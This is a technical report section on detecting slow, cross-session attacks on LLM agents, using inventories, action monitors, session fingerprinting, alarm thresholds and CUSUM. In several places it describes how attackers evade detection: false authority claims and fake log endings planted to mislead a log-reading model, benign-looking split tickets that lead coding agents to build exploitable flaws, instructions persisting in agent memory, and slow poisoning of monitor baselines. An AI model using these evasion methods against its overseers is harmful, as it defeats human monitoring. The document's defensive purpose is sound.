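The CSTM-Bench results support Isak and Dressman's point that a cover story can disguise intent. The rewriter changed only the users' words and kept the concrete details, yet the full-log reader then found only 13 attacks, down from 23. However, Isak and Dressman didn't test Magnet against an attacker who tries to disguise the outputs. Such an attacker might ask for a component in an unusual format or a general-purpose version, which the model that marks the inventory might not recognise.

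Pramod and colleagues provide further evidence for monitoring the agent's actions. They gave two monitors the same history. One judged whether the tasks in the conversation added up to a harmful intent, and the other judged the agent's latest action. They scored each monitor by how often it rated a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. On split-up requests, the two were almost equal, at 0.960 and 0.952. On prompt injections in tool results, the intent monitor scored 0.521 and the action monitor 0.985.

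Stated intent and obtained components can give different pictures of the same user:

| Case | The user's requests | Components in the user's inventory |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker with a good cover story | Look legitimate | Accumulate |
| An attacker whom the agent always refuses | Look harmful | None |
| A security trainer preparing a phishing exercise | Look legitimate | Accumulate |
| A victim whose agent has stored a stranger's instruction | Look innocent | Accumulate under the victim's name |

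The refused attacker is the best reason to keep a record of intent. Ten failed attempts leave the inventory empty, but the firm would still want to know about them before the attacker tries again. The security trainer and the attacker with a good cover story look the same in both columns, so a detector that uses only these two signals can't tell them apart. Someone has to check the story outside the log, such as by asking the user's manager whether the exercise is real.

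The last row matters because an investigator using an inventory can blame the wrong person. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, planted instructions in agents' memory files and scheduled tasks. Across five models, the instructions kept taking effect over five rounds with no measurable decline. Isak and Dressman left memory out of their experiments and assumed that sessions were independent. If the firm's agents have long-term memory, an investigator should trace each component back to the input that prompted it before treating the account's owner as the attacker.

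If a firm keeps the two signals separate, as Isak and Dressman recommend, it can set a threshold for each. The inventory could trigger the first alert because it takes little work to update and is easy to check. A model could then read the user's messages from the sessions that contributed components, which would be far less text than the full history, and a person could review both signals.

### When text in the log addresses the detector

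All four detectors use a language model to read text that an attacker may have influenced. The attacker can include sentences meant for the detector, such as a claim that the security team has already approved the activity. CSTM-Bench contains two forms of this manipulation. In one, messages that look harmless separately form an instruction when the software combines them in one log. In the other, the attacker completes the attack and then adds a session asking reviewers to disregard the attack as an authorised exercise. Azarafrooz counts a detector that obeys as having missed the attack.

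In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how well such text works on a model that analyses security logs. They inserted it into synthetic attack records, using 120 in each test. Crude orders to ignore all previous instructions never got an attack labelled as harmless. False claims of authority succeeded 68% of the time when the model had only a basic prompt. The rate fell to 15% when the software put tags around each field and warned the model that the contents were untrusted.

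Summaries were easier to corrupt than labels. Text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a reassuring verdict distorted 96% of summaries with the basic prompt, and 38% when the software forced the summary into a fixed form. The model often left the attack out or played it down without calling it harmless, so a check for false "harmless" labels would not have detected the distortion. Across all types of text and tasks, the average success rate was 26.6% with the basic prompt and 11.8% with the strongest defence. The only model tested was GPT-4o-mini, which is old and small, so newer models may do better. On the other hand, the attackers in the test had no chance to adapt to the defences.

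The detector's design can limit the damage. A single-session judge and an inventory both process each session in a separate call, so an instruction in the fifth session can't change what the model concluded about the first four. In a full-log reader, one sentence can affect the verdict on the whole log. The bounded reader is also exposed, although Azarafrooz treats it as free of this hazard. The model still reads the original text of the stored messages, and the filter might well store a message addressed to a security reviewer because such messages are unusual. Magnet reads only the agent's outputs, so it doesn't see the user's words unless the agent repeats them.

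Another option is to search most of the log with ordinary software instead of having a model read it. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, a tool that shows a model sample lines from a log. The model then writes a program that searches the full log in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the program can affect. The prompt includes an instruction to treat the sample lines as examples of the format, not as commands. For less trusted logs, the paper suggests removing suspicious text from the samples, having a person check the program, or generating the program several times and comparing the results.

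Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields behind any verdict of "harmless", and that people treat its verdict on a serious alert as advice. A firm can enforce the second recommendation in software. If the inventory rule has fired, the software should not let a model close the case with a reassuring summary.

### When the parts accumulate in a codebase

A slow attack is easier to inspect if its parts end up in something the defender owns. In *MOSAIC-Bench*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) studied an attacker who writes tickets, or work requests, for a coding agent. In one example, the first ticket adds a free-form field to user records, the second lets users edit it, and the third fixes a bug that prevents the edits from being saved. Each request is ordinary, but together they let users store data that other parts of the program might later trust.

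The benchmark contains 199 sets of three tickets. The agent works on each ticket in a fresh session, and a test program then tries to exploit the finished software. Across nine coding agents, 53% to 86% of the sets produced an exploitable flaw, and the agents refused only two tickets in total. Steinberg and Gal also gave four of the agents the same changes in a single request. These agents produced flawed code in 0% to 20.4% of cases. Some refused and others wrote a safer version.

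Letting an agent remember all three tickets lowered the share of exploitable results by 22.6 percentage points for GPT-5.3, 15.4 for Sonnet 4.6, 10.4 for Opus 4.6 and 2.0 for GPT-5.4. The paper states that memory closes about half of the gap between split and single requests, but in its own figures for these four models, memory closes only 4% to 35% of the gap.

The defender can also have someone review the finished code. Isak and Dressman see this as the main difference from attacks whose parts only the attacker combines. But even a reviewer with all three changes can miss the flaw. Ten AI reviewers approved an average of 24.8% of the exploitable changes, or 16.4% when they also had the rest of the codebase. Five reviewers approved between 3.0% and 17.6% when Steinberg and Gal told them to think like an attacker and name a specific type of flaw before rejecting anything.

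The new instructions made even a small model useful. Gemma-4-E4B found 88.4% of the flaws at a cost of about a tenth of a cent per review, and wrongly rejected 4.6% of 608 real code changes. These figures probably make the new instructions look better than they are, because Steinberg and Gal selected the tickets, about half of some 400 candidates, partly by whether they got past reviewers with ordinary instructions. An attacker who knew about the new instructions could also design tickets to get past them.

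Parts of an attack can also accumulate outside code. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) tested attacks in which an agent's skills pass malicious content from one session to the next through saved files. The attacks succeeded in 64.7% of 1,890 runs. In 53.0% of all runs, the attack succeeded and the agent also completed the user's legitimate task, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

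To catch attacks like these, a firm should review not only each change when it arrives but also the accumulated code or files as a whole, at regular intervals. If a reviewer finds a flaw that three tickets created together, the firm can use the audit trail to identify who wrote them and which other tickets that person submitted.

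## Linking sessions from different accounts and agents

A list of what one user has obtained is of little use against someone who opens a new account for each step. In June 2025 OpenAI described a malware developer who did this in an operation it called ScopeCreep. The developer signed up with temporary email addresses, used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one improvement to the code, and then abandoned the account. Grouping those records by account would show many users with one conversation each.

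Other operations run many accounts at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude so they could train their own models on the answers. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges. The companies bought access through resellers, and according to The Hacker News (2026), one reseller's network managed more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and replaced any that Anthropic banned. The network also mixed in unrelated requests, which TryHackMe describes as a way to make detection harder.

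An attacker who hides instructions in outside content that agents read doesn't need an account. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, give the example of a coding agent that reads a review comment containing a hidden instruction to send out a login key. Minutes later, a customer-support agent run by another team receives a reworded version, and then a data-analysis agent receives a third. Each agent's monitor may flag one suspicious call and close the case. The three sessions use the victims' accounts, so grouping sessions by account would separate the parts of the attack.

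### Other keys for grouping sessions

A defender can use anything that sessions have in common as a key for grouping them. A good key is hard for the attacker to change and rare among innocent people. The ratings below are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Key | How easily an attacker can change it | Innocent people who may share it |
|---|---|---|
| User account | In minutes, with a new email address | Few, unless a team shares a login |
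| Payment method | With some effort and cost, although free accounts may not need one | A household, or everyone with the same company card |
| Device | Fairly easily, by resetting it or using a virtual machine | Families and users of shared computers |
| Network address | In minutes, through a proxy | Possibly thousands, in an office or on a mobile network |
| Credential, such as an access key | By obtaining another one | A team with a shared key, or the owner of a stolen one |
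| Target, such as a receiving bank account | With difficulty, because the attack depends on it | Few for an obscure account, many for a popular supplier |
| Reused content | Easily for exact wording, less easily for meaning | Anyone who received the same mail or copied the same template |

The first four keys describe the attacker's identity or equipment, which the attacker can replace without changing the plan. A thief who wants invoice payments must give the agents an account to receive them, and opening a new one for every victim takes time and money. In the van case, a search for transfers to the account ending 7306 could therefore connect sessions that share no user, device or network address. When an attack comes through outside content, the target and the content are usually the only useful keys, because the others identify the victims.

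Joining accounts automatically can quickly group unrelated people. Suppose the customer with six voucher accounts uses one of them from an office where 400 colleagues also shop. If the software merges all accounts that share any key, the shared payment card joins the six accounts and the office network adds the 400 colleagues. The software should store each link with its type, and shouldn't extend a group through a key that many people share, such as an office network, unless the accounts also share a rarer one.

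Anthropic's investigation combined matching network addresses, details of the requests and signs of shared infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. Isak and Dressman leave grouping by network address to future work, so their inventory is still untested with that grouping.

### Fingerprints of behaviour

If the attacker changes every obvious key, the sessions may still resemble each other in how they proceed. Park and colleagues built Asynchronous Attribution Fingerprint Vectors, which they presented in July 2026, to measure this resemblance. The software runs at a gateway that all the agents share, and describes each session with three lists of numbers:

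- **Structure:** how often each tool call, pair of calls and run of three calls occurs, with a mark for success or failure. The list also covers what the agent tries after a failed call and which broad attack tactics its tools could serve.
- **Timing:** the number of calls, the length of the session, the gaps between calls and the amounts of data.
- **Style:** how often each run of three to five characters or bytes occurs in the prompt, with more weight for unusual runs. This picks up punctuation, word endings and habits of phrasing.

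The software compares two sessions list by list, using the cosine of the angle between the lists. The cosine is 1 if two lists of counts have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. If one session made two searches, one file read and one outgoing message, and another made one of each, the cosine is (2×1 + 1×1 + 1×1)/(√6 × √3) ≈ 0.94. The overall score for sessions s and s′ is a weighted sum:

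K(s, s′) = 0.6 × structure + 0 × timing + 0.4 × style

With a structure similarity of 0.94 and a style similarity of 0.30, the score is 0.68. Park and colleagues chose the weights by trying all combinations in steps of 0.1 on labelled campaigns, then kept them fixed. They gave timing no weight because it added nothing useful in their data, where a test program controlled the delays. It might help more in real traffic.

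HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, then looks for dense groups of similar sessions. It can leave a session unassigned, which is important because most sessions belong to no campaign. Each group must have at least three sessions, so it can't report a two-session attack as a group of its own.

### What an AUC of 0.82 measures

Of the 2,000 synthetic sessions in the test set, 70% are benign, 15% are isolated attacks and 15% belong to campaigns. Each of the 24 invented attackers is responsible for about a dozen campaign sessions. The main measure is the area under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 0.82 means that a random pair of sessions from the same campaign scores higher than a random pair from different campaigns 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

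| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights (0.6, 0, 0.4) | 0.818 |
| Structure and style with equal weights | 0.825 |
| Structure only | 0.784 |
| Style only | 0.707 |
| Timing only | 0.562 |
| Best single-session detector, adapted | 0.522 |
| Best language-model judge, reading in batches | 0.506 |

The last two baselines score near chance, but neither had much opportunity to do better. The single-session detectors only rate how dangerous a session looks, and the test treated two sessions with similar ratings as likely to share an attacker. The language models read the sessions in 40 batches of 50. If the batches were random, two sessions from one campaign would have only a 2.5% chance of being in the same batch. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a model may beat their fingerprints when all the sessions fit into one prompt. The equal-weights result shows that the signal comes from the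 features and depends little on the choice of weights.

A more serious limitation is that the AUC was calculated only from pairs of campaign sessions, so it measures how well the method separates one attacker from another once the ordinary traffic has been removed. When Park and colleagues ranked all 1,999,000 possible pairs in the test set, only two of the top 20 were real links, and the top 100 contained five of the 1,728 real ones. That is still far better than chance, because fewer than one pair in a thousand is a real link, but an analyst working down from the top of the list would find mostly false leads.

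### Attackers who disguise their habits

Simple disguises had little effect on the AUC. It was 0.816 with no disguise, 0.816 when the attackers altered one kind of feature and 0.807 when they reworded prompts, varied the timing and shuffled tool calls all at once. The clusters' match with the real campaigns fell more, from 0.295 to 0.237 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In a separate test with 800 sessions, attackers who knew which features the method used lowered the AUC from 0.852 to 0.833.

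Park and colleagues report in an appendix that stronger rewording and decoy tool calls reduced the AUC to 0.680 in earlier internal runs. They put the smaller drop in their main results because others can reproduce it. A defender should plan for the larger drop, since real attackers can use decoys too.

Nobody tested an attacker who can see the detector's scores and keep adjusting until it no longer links the sessions. With that kind of feedback, the rewriter in CSTM-Bench got most flagged sessions past the single-session judge. A firm should therefore hide the scores from users and agents. Even without the scores, an attacker may learn something by watching which accounts the firm suspends together.

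The AUC was also lower on traces from working agent frameworks, at 0.704 for OpenClaw and between 0.663 and 0.713 for LangGraph. Incomplete logs lowered it too. On the main test set, it fell to 0.757 when half the tool records were lost and to 0.784 when the prompts were removed. Without prompts, the AUC on the first LangGraph test fell to 0.564, close to guessing. A firm that deletes prompts early may therefore need to keep a text fingerprint if it wants to link sessions later.

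### Fifty million pairs

The number of possible links grows with the square of the number of sessions. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n sessions, so 10,000 sessions form 49,995,000 pairs. A detector that wrongly links 1% of unrelated pairs would produce about 500,000 false links. If 20 of the sessions belong to one campaign, they form 190 true pairs. Even if the detector found all 190, an analyst would have to check about 2,600 links for each correct one.

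The firm therefore has to reduce the number of pairs before scoring any. Park and colleagues suggest filtering out low-risk sessions first, then comparing only those from the same customer organisation, tool family and period. If a filter keeps 200 of the 10,000 sessions, there are 19,900 pairs left and about 199 false links. But if the filter can't distinguish a slow attack's sessions from others, it would keep only 2% of those too, which is less than one session on average from a campaign of 20, so there would usually be nothing to link.

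Comparing only sessions from the same period has a similar drawback. Splitting a month's sessions by day reduces the number of pairs to about 1.7 million, but if the parts of an attack are two weeks apart, no two of them will be in the same batch.

Selecting sessions by something the attack requires is safer. An attacker who wants to redirect payments must get some agent to change a payee or make a transfer, so the firm can start with sessions in which an agent did either. It can then compare only those that share a rare item, such as a receiving account or the hash of an outside document. If this leaves 100 groups of ten sessions, the firm would compare 4,500 pairs and get about 45 false links, which a person could check. This method misses attacks whose sessions share no rare item, so the firm could also run the fingerprint comparison on a small set of sessions that another detector has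 flagged.

Park and colleagues intend their scores for ranking cases, not for blocking anyone. In their data, benign sessions also formed clusters, because people who do the same job tend to use tools in the same order.

### Lessons from intrusion detection in ordinary networks

Security researchers have worked for years on intruders who stay in a company's network for days or weeks. Cheng, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Kairos*, present a detector that links the stages of such an intrusion without comparing every pair of events. It reads a provenance graph whose nodes are programs, files and network connections. Kairos then works as follows:

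1. A neural network trained on normal activity predicts the type of each new event from the recent history of the nodes involved. A poor prediction means that the event is unusual.
2. The software divides time into 15-minute windows. In each window it picks out nodes that are both involved in unusual events and rare in past activity.
3. If a new window shares one of these suspicious nodes with an earlier window, the software puts both in the same queue, however much time has passed between them.
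4. It multiplies the windows' scores to get a score for the queue, and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold.
5. It then reduces the queue to a small graph for a person to read.

In one simulated intrusion, an attacker installed malicious programs on a machine and used one of them again a few days later. The log had 32.4 million events, of which about 3,100 belonged to the attack. Kairos reduced the log to a graph with 20 nodes and about 30 edges. Across eight datasets, it flagged every time window that contained part of an attack, but in the worst case 56% of the flagged windows were false alarms. Cheng and colleagues attribute some of the false alarms to programs that the attacker might still have controlled.

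The linking step adapts well to agents. A document, a saved note or a receiving account can take the place of the rare file, and looking up a shared item finds the sessions that belong together. Kairos measures rarity as ln(N/(N_v + 1)), where N is the number of windows and N_v is the number that contain the item. If the firm counts sessions instead of windows, a document that appears in two of 10,000 sessions scores 8.1, and an office network that appears in 4,999 scores 0.7. The score gives the firm a simple way to keep common items from linking everyone's sessions.

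The comparison with normal activity carries over less well to agents. Kairos needs training data from a period without an attacker, and an agent's normal work changes whenever someone gives it a new task. Similar changes already make detection less accurate in ordinary networks. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Kairos and four similar systems on data from two commercial security services. The average AUC fell by 26.77% when the systems learned from one machine and ran on another, and by 38.03% when the operating system also changed. Three systems wrongly flagged more than 23% of items when legitimate activity kept changing. To compare the systems, Xiao and colleagues had Kairos mark individual nodes, so their results don't test how well it links windows.

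Published scores in this field also need careful reading. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) examines ThreaTrace, another detector of this type, which has a reported precision of 0.938 on one dataset. Only seven of its 994 alarms were for nodes labelled as part of the attack, but the scoring method also counted alarms near an attack node as correct. Moon and colleagues also found fixed daily cutoffs in the released code for Kairos, with no explanation of where they came from. A firm that buys a cross-session detector should ask what share of the alarms themselves were correct.

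### Sharing indicators between organisations

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that attackers increasingly use models from several developers, so even a provider that links all of its own accounts may see only part of a campaign. Developers already exchange some findings. According to TryHackMe, industry partners who had observed the same actors supported some of Anthropic's attributions, and TechRepublic's *New OpenAI Report* describes OpenAI sharing intelligence with partner platforms.

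Exact indicators, such as a malicious web address or a receiving account, are the easiest to share. For sensitive lists, Park and colleagues mention private set intersection, which lets two parties find the entries they have in common without revealing the rest. But exact matching fails when an attacker rewords a prompt.

Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, propose a fingerprint that still matches after rewording. They designed it for separate services inside one company, where privacy rules prevent staff from sharing users' prompts. When one service detects a suspicious prompt, the software does the following:

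1. It replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders.
2. It converts the text into an embedding.
3. It keeps only the sign of each number in the embedding, as a one or a zero.
4. It flips some of these bits at random. Each bit stays the same with probability p = e^α/(e^α + 1), where a smaller α means more noise.
5. It sends the result to the other services, which count how many bits differ from the fingerprints in their own logs. They return only the number of matches.

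At α = 2, the software flips about 12% of the bits, or 92 of the 768 in a fingerprint. At this setting, BinaryShield scored an F1 of 0.94 on fully paraphrased attacks, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older fingerprint based on wording. In a search of 100,000 entries, the correct match came first 79.2% of the time and was in the top five 92.9% of the time. The embeddings without privacy protection put it first 85.3% of the time. At α = 1, which adds more noise, the correct match came first only 44% of the time in a log of 50,000 entries.

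Every query in those searches had a true match, so the percentages don't show how many false matches a service would get when an attack had never reached it. A language model wrote the paraphrases, all in English. Gill and colleagues did not test whether someone could reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint. The random flips give a formal guarantee for each bit, but a much weaker one for all 768 bits together. Because matching works by comparing fingerprints, someone who guesses a prompt can compute the guess's fingerprint and check whether it is close to the original.

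Separate companies would also have to use the same embedding model and agree on who may search for what. The redaction step removes the receiving account, which is often the best link between payment frauds, so they would have to share that separately. A careless or dishonest member could submit an innocent customer's details. A match from outside should therefore prompt a firm to search its own records, and the firm should suspend an account only if those records support it.

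### Linking the wrong people by writing style

Writing style is the riskiest of these signals because many people write alike. Colleagues copy each other's prompts, and people who use the same translation tool or writing assistant may produce similar text. Park and colleagues tested this by giving each simulated attacker two styles and having several attackers share each style. They compared pairs with the same attacker but different styles against pairs with different attackers but the same style. Style alone had an AUC of 0.271, much worse than guessing (0.5), because the method usually linked the wrong pair. Structure alone scored 0.686, and the fixed combination scored 0.599.

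These pairs were deliberately difficult, and the test had only 120 sessions, but a repeat with another model gave similar results. The same confusion could implicate innocent people. If a fraudster and an honest bookkeeper both use a popular template for payment requests, a style match could add the bookkeeper to the fraudster's group, and all her later sessions would then look like part of the campaign.

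Correctly linking two accounts can also do harm. An employee might use a separate account without her name to ask how to report misconduct by her manager. Matching her writing style to her ordinary account would identify her. This risk adds to the privacy objection to long-term profiles.

Park and colleagues advise against escalating a case on style alone and recommend showing analysts how much each kind of evidence contributed to a link. A firm can go further by comparing style only between sessions that already share a rare item, such as a receiving account. It should also restrict who can search the fingerprints and delete the ones from unflagged sessions first. If it suspends linked accounts, each owner should be able to challenge the link as well as the alleged misuse, since the bookkeeper's own sessions would contain nothing wrong.

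## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the detector

Nearly all the users a cross-session detector checks are innocent, so a false-alarm rate that looks small in a test can produce hundreds of false alarms for each real attack. This ratio can be estimated from the published results for Magnet, the detector that keeps an inventory of what each user has obtained.

### From a balanced test to a real population

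Isak and Dressman describe their test as balanced. If that means half the scenarios were harmless, Magnet raised six false alarms in 168 harmless scenarios, a rate of about 3.6%. Its recall was 75%.

Suppose a service has 100,000 users, 10 of whom are attackers. A detector with the same rates would flag 7 or 8 of the attackers and about 3,600 innocent users. Only about one alert in 480 would be real, so precision would fall from 95.5% in the test to 0.2%. The number of false alarms could plausibly range from 1,300 to 7,600, because the test's six false alarms in 168 are compatible with a true rate of 1.3% to 7.6% at the 95% confidence level.

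F1 is a poor guide to performance at this base rate. Magnet's F1 was 23 points higher than the single-session judge's, but the judge raised only three false alarms in the same test. Among the 100,000 users, the judge would flag four or five attackers and about 1,800 innocent people, so its alerts would be slightly more likely to be right than Magnet's. Magnet's advantage is that it would find three more attackers.

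Tests of other detectors have the same weakness. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' traces. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. The paper's own simple detector had an AUC of 0.879 (guessing gives 0.5). When 2% of sessions were attacks, it raised 12 false alarms for every real one. At 0.1%, only one alarm in 250 would be real.

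### Three ways to reduce false alarms

A firm can raise the threshold, add a second check or watch fewer people. The table applies each option to the service with 100,000 users. All the rates except Magnet's original figures are invented but plausible.

| Design | Attackers flagged | Innocent users flagged | False alarms per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet's rates, all users | 7.5 | 3,571 | 476 |
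| Higher threshold, with 50% recall and 0.5% false alarms | 5 | 500 | 100 |
| Second check that passes 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones | 6.8 | 179 | 26 |
| Only the 2,000 users whose agents can change payment details, including 8 of the attackers | 6 | 71 | 12 |
| The same 2,000 users, with the second check | 5.4 | 3.6 | 0.7 |

In the last design, more than half of the alerts are real, but the service misses almost half of the attackers. Two of the missed attackers are outside the group it watches, so no improvement to the detector would find them.

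The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A model that rereads the same messages will tend to repeat the error that caused the false alarm, and an attacker's cover story may mislead it too. A check that uses evidence from outside the sessions, such as login records, is better.

The number of cases that analysts can review should determine the threshold. If a team can review C cases a month and the service has N users, nearly all of them innocent, the monthly false-alarm rate can't exceed C/N. With 200 cases and 100,000 users, the limit is 0.2%, about an eighteenth of Magnet's false-alarm rate. Nobody knows what share of attacks Magnet would find at 0.2%, because Isak and Dressman report its recall at only one threshold.

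*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) also recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. Its detector looks for failed runs rather than attacks. Precision was 97% to 99% in a test where 87% of the runs had failed. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, precision would be 25% if one run in 20 failed and 6% if one in 100 did.

To set its threshold, the service can score every user's history for the past month and choose the score that only 200 users exceed. It should then keep that threshold fixed. If analysts instead reviewed the top 200 users every month, an attacker could open several noisy accounts to push the one carrying out the real attack down the list. With a fixed threshold, those accounts would make the number of alerts jump, which would be a reason to investigate.

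### Adding up small daily changes

An inventory needs distinct parts to count, but some slow attacks only change how often an ordinary action happens. Suppose the invoice assistant looks up payee details 20 times a day on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A planted instruction then makes it look up two more payees each day and copy their details into a shared file. A common daily rule raises an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations above average, which here means more than 32 lookups. A typical day during the attack has 22 lookups, so it doesn't trigger the alarm.

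The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses until they are too large to be chance. Each day's count is first converted to standard deviations from the average, z_t = (x_t − 20)/4. The sum is then

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k),

with an alarm when S_t exceeds h. The allowance k is subtracted every day so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. A usual choice is half of the shift the firm wants to detect, so k = 0.25 for a shift of half a standard deviation. The maximum with zero stops a quiet month from cancelling a later rise.

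| Day | Lookups | z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 19 | −0.25 | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 23 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 24 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 2.00 |

None of these days comes near 32 lookups, but the sum has already reached a quarter of the alarm threshold, h = 8.

A fair comparison gives both rules the same rate of false alarms. Siegmund's approximation estimates the average number of days until a CUSUM alarm. If the true shift is μ standard deviations, d = μ − k and b = h + 1.166, the average is

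(e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²).

With k = 0.25 and h = 8, the cumulative sum gives one false alarm in about 740 days, and so does the three-sigma rule. Their delays after a lasting shift are very different:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Cumulative sum | Three-sigma rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 740 days | 740 days |
| 0.25 | 84 days | 336 days |
| 0.5 | 29 days | 161 days |
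| 1 | 11 days | 44 days |
| 3 | 3 days | 2 days |

An attacker who makes two extra lookups a day obtains about 58 payees' details before the cumulative sum raises an alarm, compared with 322 under the daily rule. The daily rule is faster only for a large jump in lookups, so a firm can run both.

The false-alarm rate applies to each agent separately, so a firm that kept a sum for each of 1,000 agents would get more than one false alarm a day. To reduce this to one a week in total, it would have to raise the threshold h to about 12.4, which would increase the average time to detect a shift of half a standard deviation from 29 days to 46. A daily rule with the same false-alarm rate would take more than three years on average to detect the same shift.

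An alarm also comes with an estimate of when the change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) explains that the standard estimate is the last time the sum was at zero. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes to the model, the retrieval system, the tools and the refusal policy as possible causes, along with attacks, so the investigator can compare the estimated date with the version fields in the audit trail.

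### When the assumptions fail

These delays assume normally distributed data and independent days, but invoices bunch at the end of the month, and a busy Monday often precedes a busy Tuesday. A run of busy days can push the sum over h without any attack. Comparing each day with the same point in earlier months helps reduce these false alarms, as does counting lookups per invoice instead of per day.

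*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) applied a cumulative sum to the prediction errors of an agent's world model (its learned model of its surroundings). This produced false alarms in more than 95% of runs without any drift, because the prediction errors naturally varied over time.

A firm that changes its agent's model needs a new reference period to recalibrate the detector. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) used cumulative sums to find failing runs from the text, uncertainty and tool calls at each step. A monitor calibrated on one model and used on another, with the same tasks and tools, raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs, and its AUC was 0.527, close to guessing. Recalibrating on the new model raised the AUC to 0.885.

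A single session is often too short for this method. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested CUSUM and four other change detectors on 100-turn conversations in which the model's accuracy collapsed. None gave a reliable early warning across models, and 100 turns were enough to detect only very large drops. For slow attacks, the sum should therefore carry over from each of an entity's sessions to the next.

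### An attacker who trains the baseline

Many monitors update their baseline automatically. Suppose the firm compares each day's lookups with the average of the previous 30 days, and the attacker raises the daily number by one each month. After a year, the assistant makes 32 lookups a day, three standard deviations above the original average. But the moving average has also risen, and it trails the current rate by only about 15.5 days of growth, which is half a lookup, or 0.13 standard deviations. This gap is less than the allowance k, so the cumulative sum tends to fall back to zero.

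If the firm freezes the original average of 20, the detector eventually catches the same attack. The daily excess passes k after 30 days, and the sum then starts to grow. Ignoring random variation, it crosses 8 on about day 74, when the assistant is making two or three extra lookups a day. The firm also has to freeze the standard deviation, or an attacker can widen the normal range by causing erratic bursts of activity.

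Security researchers knew of this weakness long before language-model agents existed. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, warned that learning normal behaviour from live data invites adversaries to manipulate that data, and tested such attacks on a network anomaly detector. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived limits on how far an attacker can shift a detector that learns as it runs. An unconstrained attacker can succeed, but suitable external constraints can make the attack arbitrarily difficult. One condition they analysed was a limit on the attacker's share of the traffic. A firm could similarly cap how much any one user contributes to the baseline.

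*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) applies a frozen reference to agents. The monitor records how an agent behaves when the firm first authorises it and never updates that record. In one simulation of 300 steps, low-risk tools fell from 72% of the agent's calls to 26%, yet the agent broke no rule that checks actions one at a time. In the scenarios Fernandez tested, the monitor detected the drift 9 to 258 steps after it began. The simulations were small and Fernandez designed the drift, so these delays don't predict performance against a real attacker.

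However, a frozen baseline will cause repeated false alarms if the firm takes on more suppliers, because honest lookups will rise. *ARC-2* (2026), which covers continuous compliance checks, proposes a formal review of whether the old baseline still applies when conditions have changed beyond a set limit. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, suggests anchoring the baseline to the last state that a person verified. In both cases, the baseline can change only when someone approves it.

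*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Shukla in which adaptive baselines detected goal drift, safety violations, trust shocks and cost spikes faster than static thresholds did. None of these is an attacker deliberately retraining the monitor, so the finding doesn't contradict the case for freezing the baseline. A firm can use a moving baseline to detect sudden changes and compare it with a frozen one every month to detect slow ones.

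If an attack is already under way during the reference period, the frozen baseline will include it as normal activity. Before the firm approves the period, someone should review the users and documents responsible for the most payee lookups and confirm that there is a legitimate reason for each.

### Staging harmless attacks

A firm rarely has enough real slow attacks to measure how well its detector works, so it has to stage its own. It could add a fictitious department to the staff directory and have a test account collect the department's organisation chart over six sessions. To simulate an attack through outside content, it could plant a document that contains an instruction for the assistant to save a meaningless preference. To simulate one spread over several accounts, it could open six test accounts with the same payment card. These tests are harmless, but they pass through the same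 harness, gateway and correlator as real traffic.

The drills should run at several speeds. The table shows when a rule that needs four parts should detect a six-part attack, if the firm keeps session summaries for 13 months:

| Time between parts | Alarm due | Final part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Day 3 | Day 5 |
| 1 week | Day 21 | Day 35 |
| 2 weeks | Day 42 | Day 70 |
| 2 months | About day 180 | About day 300 |
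| 5 months | Never | About day 750 |

The firm can run the fast drills live and test the slow ones in a copy of the log with altered dates. The copy tests the correlator but not the recording, so the firm still needs live drills. The detector should miss the five-month drill because the log never holds more than three of its parts at once. An alarm would mean the firm had misunderstood its retention settings.

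Somebody outside the detection team should keep the list of drills, with dates and account names, in a place that neither the analysts nor the detector can read. Otherwise the analysts may recognise a test. If an attacker describes their activity as an authorised exercise, the keeper can check the claim against the list. The firm should exclude the test accounts from its baseline, or the detector will gradually come to treat such behaviour as normal.

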